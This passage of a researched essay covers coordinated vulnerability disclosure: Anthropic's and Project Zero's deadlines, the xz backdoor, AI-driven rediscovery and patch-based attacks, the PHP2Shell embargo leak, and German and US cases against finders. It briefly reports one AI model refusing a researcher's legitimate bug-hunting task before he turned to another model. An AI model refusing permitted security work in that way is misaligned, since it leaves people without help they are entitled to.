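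Anthropic's policy is narrower. It covers open-source software, but closed-source software only where Anthropic is authorised to do security research. That limit makes sense for a company that uses AI models to look for flaws, because searching a closed product without permission can be illegal, but it suits chance discoveries badly. If Anthropic's staff came across a flaw in a closed-source payroll program that the company used, they would normally have permission to use the program but not to test it, so Anthropic's policy, unlike OpenAI's, would not specify whom to contact.

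When Claude finds a flaw, an outside security firm sometimes learns of it before the maintainer does. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes such firms, which sort through the findings and notify the maintainers. Each firm that knows of a flaw could leak it, but without the firms, volunteer maintainers would have to sort out the false alarms themselves.

Even filtered reports can be more than maintainers can handle. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably recent, and projects may have patched flaws without telling Anthropic. Still, the figures are a problem for the vendor-first rule, which assumes that a vendor who hears of a flaw can do something about it. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending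 it many reports, and it includes a candidate patch when it has one.

A contract can also limit who is told about a flaw. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model for security work. These partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let them share findings with open-source maintainers, regulators and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). According to Tech Brew, the partners themselves had originally asked for confidentiality. An organisation may well want to hide weaknesses in its own systems, but a confidentiality clause that covers every finding can also stop it from telling the only party able to fix a flaw.

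Both policies cover flaws that the AI developer itself discovers and reports, but neither makes clear what a model should do when it finds the flaw in the plugin while working for somebody else's shop.

### The xz backdoor

Telling the vendor first also assumes that the vendor wants to remove the flaw. In March 2024 Andres Freund found a flaw that a maintainer had apparently planted.

Freund works on PostgreSQL, an open-source database, and is not a security researcher. He was checking whether a colleague's change made the database slower. The differences were only 1 or 2%, so he needed an otherwise idle machine, and he noticed that SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers, occasionally used a lot of processor time. He told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, in *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), that he measured the login delay later, as a quick way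 to check whether the suspicious code was active. In the popular version of the story, the delay is what first bothered him. A login attempt that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8.

Freund traced the activity to liblzma, part of a compression package called xz. There was no obvious reason for it to be busy during a login. A few weeks earlier he had seen strange memory errors involving the same library but had given up on them for lack of time. This time he kept going and found that someone had hidden a backdoor in the release files of xz. It interfered with how SSH checked who was logging in.

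Normally he would have written to xz's two maintainers. Lasse Collin had designed the file format and looked after the project as an unpaid hobby. The other used the name Jia Tan and had first sent a small, harmless patch in October 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how other accounts, probably fake, then complained about slow progress until Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, shared control. From November 2022, bug reports sent to the project's address went to both maintainers. Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024.

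A report to that address would therefore have gone to the person who planted the flaw. Freund didn't know the whole history, but he could see that someone had used one maintainer's account to add the malicious files and then adjust them over several weeks. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, thought this was more likely to be the maintainer than an intruder who had taken over the account, because the same person had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. He told the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) that writing to the project's security contact would only have encouraged the attackers to break into every machine they could find before it was too late.

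Nobody needed a patch from xz either. The Linux distributions, which package Linux together with thousands of other programs, could fix the problem themselves by going back to an earlier version. So there was neither of the usual reasons for telling the vendor first.

Freund told Debian, the distribution he was using. Red Hat, which makes another distribution, dates his email to Debian's security team to Wednesday 27 March. He still thought the problem was specific to Debian's package. This mistake was fortunate, because if he had taken the problem for an ordinary bug in xz, he might well have written to the address that Jia Tan read. Once he realised that the backdoor came from xz itself, he reported it to distros@, a private mailing list for the security teams of many distributions. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates both private reports to 28 March, which may be when he wrote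 to distros@.

Debian's team had meanwhile told Red Hat, which brought in CISA because the private list reached too few of the organisations that might be affected. Red Hat and CISA opened a shared case that grew to 48 participants, including competing software companies and national response teams. With that many recipients, the chance of a leak would be about 5% at CERT/CC's illustrative odds. On Friday 29 March, Freund published his findings on oss-security, a public mailing list. According to him, the private stage lasted a few days.

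Some readers thought even that delay was too long. Solar Designer (2024), the list moderator who had proposed holding the news back for a day, replied in the same thread that the delay had let several distributions return to safe versions and prepare advisories, so that users could install an update as soon as they heard. He added that it had also reduced the number of machines the attacker could exploit if publication provoked a reaction. Tavis Ormandy (posting as taviso) objected that the delay kept everybody else from reacting, and worried that the government agencies might want time to protect the systems they cared about first. Anderson (2024) thought the participants had handled this case acceptably but pointed out that many people who need such warnings are not on the private list.

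Later discoveries partly support Ormandy. Within days of publication, investigators found that only the holder of a particular private key could use the backdoor. Earlier publication would not have let other criminals use it, and the attacker already could. But nobody knew this on 28 March, and Freund feared that others would quickly work out how to get in. The secret also seems to have been kept, because on the day Debian quietly went back to an older version, Jia Tan was still asking Ubuntu, another distribution, to adopt the backdoored one.

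Another reason Freund accepted a short delay was that he would have been quite hesitant to write to the private list at all if the distributions on it got no time to prepare.

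## How long are the details kept private?

Most finders who publish a policy keep a flaw's details private for between 45 and 120 days while the vendor works on a patch. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, both announced moves towards 30 days. The private stage of the xz case lasted only a few days, but the Linux distributions could go back to an older version. Fixing an ordinary flaw requires new code, and somebody has to decide how long the vendor gets to write it.

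### What a deadline does

A finder who works to a fixed deadline gives the vendor the publication date in her first message. The vendor then has a reason not to delay, because on that date its customers will learn of a flaw it has left open. The deadline also saves the finder a negotiation. The looser standard in rain forest puppy's policy gave the vendor whatever time a repair reasonably needed, so the two sides had to argue about what was reasonable. A fixed date suits a finder with little time, such as a contractor whose job ends on Friday and who cannot spend three months discussing a vendor's progress.

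If the vendor has not released a patch by the disclosure date, the finder must either publish a flaw that users cannot yet patch or keep the details private for longer. If she waits, the next vendor has less reason to believe she will publish on the date she sets.

CERT/CC normally publishes the details 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. OpenAI does not commit to any dates.

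From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule, which Willis (2021) introduced. The vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details that day. For example, if a vendor released a patch on day 20, the details came out on day 50. A vendor that promised a patch within two weeks after the deadline could get a 14-day grace period, but the details still came out by day 120.

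In 2025 Project Zero added an earlier announcement, made about a week after it reports a flaw (Willis, 2025). The announcement names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. Project Zero hoped this would help companies that build other people's code into their own products prepare for the patch.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Vendors have an economic reason to delay repairs, because they pay for them while their customers suffer much of the damage from an attack. Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models this mathematically. In the model, the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, and a public body can correct this by shortening the time the details are kept private. A longer private period does not always produce a better patch in the model, even though it gives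 the vendor more time to work.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq. They estimated that publication multiplied the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if vendors that have not yet patched have a 1% chance of doing so each day, half of them will have patched after about 69 days. If the daily chance is 2.5%, it takes about 27 days.

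This finding supports Miller against Spafford, who doubted in 1994 that publication would hurry vendors. But the study was observational, so the flaws that became public early may have differed from the others in ways that affected how fast vendors repaired them. It also measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to hurry vendors by making them expect publication.

Project Zero (2019) wrote in its FAQ, last updated in July 2025, that its researchers had earlier let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. After the team introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster to reports about the same product over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

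From February 2015, when Project Zero introduced the grace period, to July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws. Vendors repaired 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a patch. About one repair in eight came in the two weeks after the 90-day deadline, which would be unlikely if vendors ignored it. This suggests that many vendors plan their work around the deadline.

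An earlier figure deserves less weight. Google (2015) reported in February that year that vendors had repaired 85% of 154 fixed flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 flaws that Project Zero had both filed and seen fixed since October 2014. But those 73 flaws were at most four and a half months old, so any slow repairs from that period were mostly still unfinished and could not lower that percentage.

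Schoen (2022) found that average repair times fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Over the three years, Linux developers took 25 days on average, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Oracle took 109, but on only seven flaws. Schoen suspected that Microsoft's monthly update schedule slowed its repairs.

Schoen cautioned that these numbers came from small samples and that Project Zero's researchers choose their own targets, so a fall in the average may mean only that they looked at different products. Vendors may also treat Project Zero better than other finders because they know it publishes on time and its reports are reliable. A contractor who writes to the maker of a payment plugin cannot assume it will answer her as quickly.

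The evidence makes it likely that deadlines speed up repairs, but it doesn't show how short a deadline can be before vendors start to miss it. Repairs in Schoen's data took 61 days on average, and of the eight vendors with the most reports, only Linux averaged under 30 days.

### The deadlines announced in November 2026

On 13 November, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced the 90+30 rule with one called "Full X", under which Project Zero will publish every flaw X days after reporting it, patched or not. X is 90 now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. The first stage revives a 2020 trial (Willis, 2020), but without its grace period. The last stage matches the 30 days that Christey and Wysopal proposed in 2002.

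Silvanovich mainly argues that language models have made it faster to find a flaw and build an attack on it, and more likely that several people will find the same one. She adds that her team can no longer bargain over each flaw, because it now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Agreeing on whether a flaw counted as fixed often took several rounds of messages. Project Zero will still track whether flaws are fixed and tell vendors when a repair fails, but this will not change the disclosure date.

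Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. The new limits apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic gives much the same reasons as Project Zero, and adds that vendors should need less time because models can now help write the fixes.

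The two policies work differently, though they sound similar in a brief summary. The table shows how many days after a flaw is reported its full technical details would normally appear.

| Policy | Vendor patches on day 20 | Vendor patches on day 40 | Vendor never patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 90+30 (until November 2026) | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 90 (now) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
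| Project Zero, Full 60 (from February 2027) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero, Full 30 (from January 2028) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic, high and critical (from January 2027) | 50 | 30, or 70 with an extension | 30, or 44 with an extension |
| Anthropic, other flaws (from January 2027) | 50 | 70 | 45, or 59 with an extension |

Project Zero's current stage keeps most details private for longer than the rule it replaced. If a vendor patches a flaw on day 20, its users now have 70 days to install the patch before the details appear, up from 30. This gives vendors more reason to patch quickly, because each day they save gives users another day to install the patch. Under Full 30, users will have ten days after a day-20 patch.

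Anthropic may add 14 days if the vendor asks and is making progress. As the table shows, the extension lets a vendor that expects to finish on day 40 meet the deadline and get the 30-day wait that follows a patch. Otherwise, the details would come out ten days before the patch. Someone at Anthropic has to decide whether the vendor's progress is good enough, a kind of bargaining that Project Zero has given up.

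The policies also differ on severity. Silvanovich argues that it should not affect the date, because it changes how much harm an attacker can do with a flaw but not how likely the attacker is to find it. Rescorla's inequality gives her some support. If a flaw is ten times as severe, and both secret attacks and attacks after publication do ten times the damage, both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor and the case for publishing does not change. The better argument for Anthropic's two limits is that a maintainer with more reports than time should repair the worst flaws first. Project Zero has less need for two limits because it reports only flaws of substantial severity. One weakness of Anthropic's policy is that Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when the two disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw "medium" gets another 15 days.

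Before setting its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports most flaws. They worried mainly that a sudden change would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also expected engineers to repair a flaw with a deadline before a more dangerous one without a deadline, which Project Zero had already heard of vendors doing. The third objection was that some vendors might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero's gradual schedule mostly addresses the first and third objections. For the second, Project Zero hopes that vendors will become fast enough to repair everything quickly.

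Both organisations allow for flaws that nobody can repair in a month. Anthropic will agree a timetable with the vendor if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if the repair requires a change to an internet standard. Project Zero promises only rare exceptions. It had made ten in 2,103 cases by July 2025, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors that it kept private for 216 days.

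Anthropic's limits do not cover flaws that an AI system found and no person has reviewed, such as those from its free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company gave no deadline for these.

Anthropic also admitted that it had not kept to its old deadline. It had reported some high and critical flaws more than 90 days earlier and still not published them. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days, after which it intends to publish. The delay may well have protected users, but it makes the new deadline less credible. Vendors have good reason to believe Project Zero will publish on time, because it had published 95 unrepaired flaws by July 2025. They will be better able to judge whether Anthropic will do the same once the extra 30 days have run out.

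Someone who finds a flaw by chance can use one of these dates, unless someone else's claim to the information prevents her from publishing. She should be more hesitant to use the shortest. Silvanovich's schedule assumes reports that are clear and reproducible and that demonstrate the flaw's effect on security, and she thinks it reasonable for vendors to treat poorer reports differently. A contractor who saw a stranger's order once, and was not allowed to test further, leaves the plugin's makers to reproduce the flaw and establish its effect on security.

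### Seven days for flaws under attack

The ordinary deadlines are meant for flaws that attackers do not yet know about. When there is evidence that attackers are already using a flaw, both Google and Anthropic cut the period to seven days. Secrecy then protects users much less, and they gain more from an early warning.

A week is very short for writing, testing and releasing a patch, so both Anthropic and Project Zero have allowed extra time. Anthropic may give a vendor actively working on a repair seven more days. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor could have three more days, and the details of a flaw patched in that time came out on day 37. Four of Project Zero's ten exceptions were for flaws under attack, and in three of those cases, all from 2020, the period stretched to about 100 days.

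If Anthropic has credible evidence of attacks, it applies the seven-day deadline regardless of how the maintainer rates the flaw's severity. The deadline can therefore depend on what counts as evidence, which became the main issue in a dispute over PHP in October 2026.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

How long it is sensible to keep a flaw private depends mostly on how soon somebody else will find it. If other people find it at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that at least one of them has done so by day t is

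1 − exp(−rt/365)

For years the best-known estimate of r was low. It came from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which used records of more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from the private group that developed them. The study calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that outsiders discovered and published each year. The median was about 5.7%. The table compares this with a hypothetical rate at which half of all flaws have a second finder within 90 days.

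| Days since the report | At 5.7% a year | At 50% in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 21% |
| 60 | 1% | 37% |
| 90 | 1.4% | 50% |
| 120 | 1.9% | 60% |

At the old rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of a second finder by less than one percentage point. That reduction is too small to justify the change if it makes vendors miss even a few more deadlines, because each miss publicly reveals an unpatched flaw. At the hypothetical rate, the same cut lowers the chance by 29 points, which might justify many more missed deadlines.

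The shorter deadline also reduces the time for which a second finder can use the flaw in secret. At the hypothetical rate, and averaged over all flaws, including those that nobody else finds, that time is about 25 days under a 90-day deadline and about 3 days under a 30-day deadline. This is a reduction of seven-eighths, compared with a little more than half for the chance of rediscovery.

The 5.7% figure is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average, using a model with a constant rate of discovery that fitted their data reasonably well. That average implies a rate of about 0.14 a year, or a 3.5% chance of discovery within 90 days. When they measured 90-day periods directly, the median was 0.87%, though medians over short periods are low because many of those periods contain no discoveries.

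Hanno Böck, a journalist who covers computer security, made a more basic objection on his blog. Ablon and Bogart could count an outsider's discovery of one of the group's flaws only if it became public. Their data would miss an attacker who found a flaw and quietly used it, which is what an embargo is meant to forestall. The 5.7% therefore seems best read as a minimum.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates. In its data, 12.7% of flaws had more than one finder, and for Android, Google's mobile operating system, the figure was 21.9%. For Android and the Chrome browser, more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the original report.

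If that pattern holds for Android alone, about 13% of Android flaws had a second finder within a month, and a 30-day deadline would have come too late for them. Such early clustering is expected when something such as a new feature or search tool draws many people to the same code at once. So the formula probably overstates what vendors and users gain from shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30, and understates the value of a repair in the first week.

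### Rediscovery in 2026

All these estimates come from the years before AI models could find serious flaws by themselves. In the spring of 2026, maintainers on the oss-security mailing list began to discuss whether embargoes still made sense. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) quotes most of the exchange. On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. The next day Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, added that several groups using language models were independently reporting the same flaw to his team while it was still under embargo.

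Bachmeyer wanted projects to refuse embargoes for flaws found with AI and to repair them in the open. He argued that secrecy slows a project down, since fewer people can help and everyone has to be careful about where they discuss the flaw. It may also achieve nothing, because someone else may already have found the same flaw with the same tool. Alan Coopersmith pointed out that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to be leaning toward the same approach.

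A participant who posted as ROI AI disagreed, arguing that public reports would put maintainers under more time pressure and help attackers, and that duplicates could be useful because they show which flaws to repair first. ROI AI also doubted that duplicates were common, having sent a dozen or so reports to one large project without hearing that any was a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer such reports, so the lack of a response was little evidence that the reports were new.

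Lang's observation is the best evidence in the thread because his team sees the reports as they arrive. But he gave no rate, and neither does Anthropic, which reports only that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. The duplicates also come from people who chose to report what they found. They prove that independent searchers with similar tools reach the same flaws within weeks, and attackers very likely do too. Whether this happens to 5% of flaws or 50% is unknown, and the choice between 90 days and 30 depends heavily on the answer.

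An embargo may still be useful even if rediscovery is common. A second finder with good intentions does no harm. An attacker who already knows about the flaw may use it sparingly to avoid detection, while publishing the details lets other attackers use it too. Bachmeyer's proposal works best for projects that can release a repair within a day or two of starting work on it in public. The makers of the payment plugin would take a larger risk because they have thousands of shops to update.

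### Attacks built from patches

Attackers who can read a patch don't have to rediscover the flaw it fixes. Christey and Wysopal warned of this in 2002, and Project Zero has long treated a public change to a program's source code as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw. Open-source projects often make that change public well before users can install it. In Schoen's figures for 2019 to 2021, the developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, published a fix an average of 12 days after the report but took another 61 days to release it to users. Chrome's developers took 5 days to publish a fix and another 25 to release it.

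Those gaps were tolerable while turning a patch into an attack took skill and patience. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor and core maintainer of the programming language OCaml, described how quickly people now react to patches. According to Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, OCaml developers had shared security patches for discussion, as they usually do a week or two before a release. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's website began to receive requests with disguised file paths, a standard way to try to get private files from a server. He concluded that automated programs were watching public code.

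The timing alone proves little, because most websites receive probes like these all the time. Madhavapeddy's own test is more telling. He gave his AI agents a slight hint that a bug existed, and they found the flaw. One model, Claude Fable, refused the task, so he used another, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

His experiment also casts some doubt on Project Zero's early announcements. The team argued that naming a product with an unrepaired flaw gives attackers nothing useful, since all complex software has flaws. That argument made sense when searching a product for flaws took months, but it is weaker if an agent can do it overnight. Still, the name of a large product is a much vaguer hint than a draft patch.

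The two new policies respond differently to attacks of this kind. Silvanovich treats the time between a patch and an attack as zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model, so Project Zero no longer waits after a patch before publishing the details. She thinks the wait gives users a false sense of secrecy. Defenders are also worse off without the details, because they seldom have time to study each patch as closely as an attacker would. Anthropic still waits, but for 30 days instead of 45, and may shorten the wait further if the details are already public or would help to stop attacks.

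Anthropic's caution has some merit, because a full explanation with working code still saves effort for attackers who are lazy or poorly equipped. But waiting to publish the details only helps against people who cannot get an AI model to explain the patch to them, and there are fewer such people every month.

Faster attacks also weaken an argument that Project Zero used to make for deadlines. The argument was that publishing an occasional unpatched flaw hardly helped attackers, because anyone skilled enough to turn the report into a working attack could have found a flaw of their own. If models now turn reports into working attacks, both publishing an unpatched flaw and leaving it unrepaired are more dangerous than before. This is probably why Project Zero is moving to 30 days in stages. Silvanovich accepts that an embargo still has some value in the short term.

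Parts of the system that vendors do not control are slower still. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote in a comment on Madhavapeddy's account that getting a CVE number through GitHub used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. A vendor with a 30-day deadline would have little time left if it waited for the number before releasing its patch. Craig-Wood releases his patches without the number and writes "CVE-PENDING" in the notes.

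### The PHP leak

The hardest recent test of an embargo came in October 2026, with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Each of the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. PHP's developers prepared patches in private and shared them with some of the companies that distribute PHP, so that they could all release the fixes on the same day.

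*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that details of the PHP flaws came out a day early. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, blamed Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) described how leaks disrupted the joint release. Chainguard had given its customers the repaired version before the agreed time, which in effect published the flaws.

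Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision by citing reports that attackers were already using the flaws. If those reports were right, the reasoning behind the seven-day rule supports him, because secrecy would mainly have protected the attackers. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, answered that the reports do not hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong decision.

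Others took the reports more seriously. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) attributes an observation from that day to Amazon, which runs a very large number of servers. The attempts did not necessarily succeed, and it remains unclear whether whoever made them had rediscovered a flaw or heard about it from someone inside the embargo. Either explanation would count against long embargoes, but only rediscovery would support an argument about AI, because by CERT/CC's arithmetic a leak is likely anyway when enough people share a secret.

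Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, his remedy protected Chainguard's customers while putting everyone else's at greater risk. He could have taken the evidence to the other participants and asked them to release immediately. An embargo among competitors works only if no one gains by leaving first, so the next group of maintainers with a serious flaw may well tell fewer companies.

Widespread attempts began soon after the release, according to Arghire. They seem to have achieved less than many people feared. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the patches, which probably helped.

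The rush was disorderly. InfoQ found that the people who run servers spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the repaired version and how to tell whether it had been installed. Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP.

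## What protects a finder who had no permission to look?

A finder who reports a flaw also reveals how she came across it. If she had no permission to look, her report can amount to a confession, and often only the vendor's goodwill protects her.

Laws against computer misuse depend mostly on authorisation, meaning permission from whoever controls the system or the data. The British *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, for example, is meant to secure computer material "against unauthorised access or modification". Under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, people commit an offence if they bypass a safeguard and access data that is not meant for them. Under both laws, unauthorised access can be an offence even if it causes no damage.

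In Germany a good motive is no defence either. Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* that the offence is complete as soon as someone becomes able to reach the data, even if she never does so. This is hard on incidental finders, who often learn that they have gone too far only when they see something they shouldn't. They make their position worse if they confirm the flaw by opening more of other people's data.

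She could ask for permission before going further, but vendors seldom give it. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the people responsible for IT products did not reply to a request to test them. An independent researcher in the EU who tried something similar got replies from 15%, and only about 13% of the people contacted allowed testing without restrictive conditions. Some replies took months. Even a professional tester with a signed agreement can run into trouble if the flaw is in a component or system that the agreement doesn't cover.

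### The Modern Solution case

In June 2021 a freelance programmer in western Germany was looking into a database error for a client. The client used software from a company called Modern Solution, which connected small online shops to large marketplaces such as Otto and Kaufland. According to Scherschel's *Modern Solution*, the programmer traced the problem to a connection between the software and a database on the company's own servers. The program file contained the database password, unencrypted and the same for every customer. He used it to connect, and found the names, addresses and account details of about 700,000 shoppers, most of whom had nothing to do with his client.

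The flaw became public on 23 June, the same day the programmer reported it to Modern Solution. Byrd (2021), in *Data leak at Modern Solution*, relays the sequence of events from a heise Security article published that October. The programmer first approached Mark Steier, a blogger who covers online retail, and Steier advised him to tell the company. He did so the next morning and set a three-day deadline. By his account, Modern Solution curtly denied the flaw but then took the server offline. Steier asked for a comment without success and published a detailed post the same day. The article calls this clumsy, although the flaw was apparently no longer open when the post appeared.

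On 15 September police searched the programmer's home and took all his work equipment: a PC, five laptops, a phone and five storage devices.

The two sides disagreed about why the consultant had connected. Modern Solution told the police that he wanted to harm the company because he was working on a rival product, according to Scherschel's second report, *Modern Solution*. Dark Reading's *German IT Consultant Fined Thousands for Reporting Security Failing* reports that the company also alleged he had got the password through insider knowledge. He insisted that he had only been looking for the bug that was troubling his client. His lawyers argued that the data was meant for him because Modern Solution had supplied the client with the software and everything in it, including the password.

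Prosecutors spent much of the trial trying to show that he had used a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into something like its source code. He said he had opened the file in a text editor and read the password. According to Scherschel, in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*, the court never examined the file. Investigators found traces of decompiling on his computers, but they dated from after he had accessed the database.

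The programmer's method did not affect the outcome. The local court in Jülich first refused to try the case, on the grounds that the data was not effectively protected. The regional court in Aachen overruled it in July 2023 and held that a password was enough protection. In January 2024 the Jülich court convicted the programmer and fined him 3,000 euros. The judge thought lawmakers had meant to punish hacking as such when they tightened the law in 2007, so a barrier that was "not easy for everyone" to get around was sufficient.

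The Aachen court dismissed his appeal in November 2024, and the higher regional court in Cologne found no legal error in July 2025. He then filed a constitutional complaint, arguing that the proceedings had been unfair and that the conviction restricted his freedom to practise his profession. In September 2025 three judges of the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear it and gave no reasons.

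The courts punished the finder in the Modern Solution case for entering the database, not for publicizing the flaw. He would have committed the same offence if he had given the company 90 days before going public, though it might have been less eager to go to the police.

The most useful part of the case for other incidental finders is the Aachen judges' remark that the defendant could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he realised he could see other people's customer data. Instead he took screenshots. Several observers told Scherschel that the screenshots were decisive in the appeal, because they proved he had reached the data and should have known he was committing an offence.

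It isn't clear how this remark fits with the rule that the offence is complete once someone gains access. The most likely explanation is that he could believe the database held only his client's data until he saw otherwise. One regional court's remark is not much to rely on, but an incidental finder would still be wise to stop at the first record that shouldn't be there and describe it in words instead of taking a screenshot. This weakens the report, since a vendor would like to have a screenshot as evidence.

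The password mattered a great deal. In August 2021 the programmer Lilith Wittmann faced criminal proceedings after publicising flaws in CDU Connect, a German political party's app. The party withdrew its complaint under political pressure. Berlin prosecutors then dropped the case because the data had no protection against access and was technically public. On that reasoning, someone who only changed an order number in the payment plugin's web addresses would probably not break section 202a.

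The rather perverse result is that a vendor has a case against the finder if it puts the password in its own program, but not if it leaves its data unprotected. Petersen and colleagues want courts to consult experts on whether a safeguard meets current standards, and to disregard it if it doesn't.

### The Missouri reporter

Officials can threaten a finder even when no password protected the data. In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, noticed that the source code of a Missouri state website for checking teachers' credentials contained teachers' Social Security numbers. Any browser can display that code. His newspaper told the state's education department and held the story until the department had removed the affected pages.

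Governor Mike Parson nevertheless called this hacking and referred it to a prosecutor. The investigation lasted until February 2022, when the county prosecutor declined to bring charges. He said there was an argument that someone had broken the law, but the case did not justify the expense.

Renaud followed the disclosure conventions closely, while the German programmer gave the vendor less than a day. Renaud still got into trouble and had to depend on a prosecutor's discretion, which the programmer also needed but did not get. Other German finders have been luckier. *Security experts reveal trivial data leaks at Legaltechs*, from heise online, describes two companies that fixed their leaks promptly and did not press charges.

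### What a bug bounty promises

Many vendors with bug bounties offer finders a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against them if they follow the programme's rules. The table lists the main clauses of Anthropic's May 2026 bug-bounty policy, which covers flaws in the company's own systems, and shows how each would apply to someone who found a flaw while doing other work.

| Clause | Rule or promise | Position of an incidental finder |
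|---|---|---|
| Systems | Test Anthropic's systems, within the limits of the programme | She may have found a flaw in a supplier's system |
| Purpose | Test for the sole purpose of finding and reporting a flaw | She had another purpose |
| Identification | Use a HackerOne email address for test accounts and put a HackerOne username in each request | She used her ordinary account |
| Methods | No denial-of-service attacks, deception of staff or attacks on other people's accounts | She usually complies |
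| Proof | Exploit the flaw no further than a reasonable proof requires | She complies if she stops early |
| Personal data | Open it only inadvertently, keep none of it and report having seen it | She complies if she made no copies |
| Disclosure | Tell no third party until Anthropic confirms in writing | She may owe her client or employer a report |
| Other laws | Comply with all applicable laws at all times | She may already have broken one |
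| Legal action | None, if Anthropic alone decides that she acted in good faith | She depends on the company's judgment |

The rule on personal data suits chance discoveries quite well because it allows for people seeing such data by accident. The main obstacle is the purpose clause, which, read literally, excludes anyone who was fixing a bug or using the product when the flaw turned up. Anthropic may well be more generous in practice, since it has reserved the decision for itself, but a finder can't know this before she reports.

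The requirement to obey every law may also exclude the finders who most need a safe harbour, because their access may have been illegal. Some programmes deal with this by declaring that testing under their rules is authorised. This is stronger than a promise not to sue, because the offence of unauthorised access depends on a lack of permission. Anthropic's policy promises only not to sue.

A company's promise doesn't bind the police or another company whose data the finder has seen. Even if Modern Solution had offered the same terms, they would hardly have helped the German programmer, because he was looking for an ordinary bug, kept screenshots of personal data, and went to a blogger without written permission.

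### What the law protects

The United States relies on a policy for prosecutors. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, in a way designed to avoid harm. A contractor who discovers a flaw while doing something else meets that definition, at best, only from the moment she notices it. The policy also gives her no right she can enforce in court. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, such as the one in Missouri, or stop a company from suing, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

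Several European countries have written protection for finders into law. Petersen and colleagues count seven that expressly permit ethical hacking and two more that waive prosecution in certain circumstances, although they warn that one of their sources is partly out of date.

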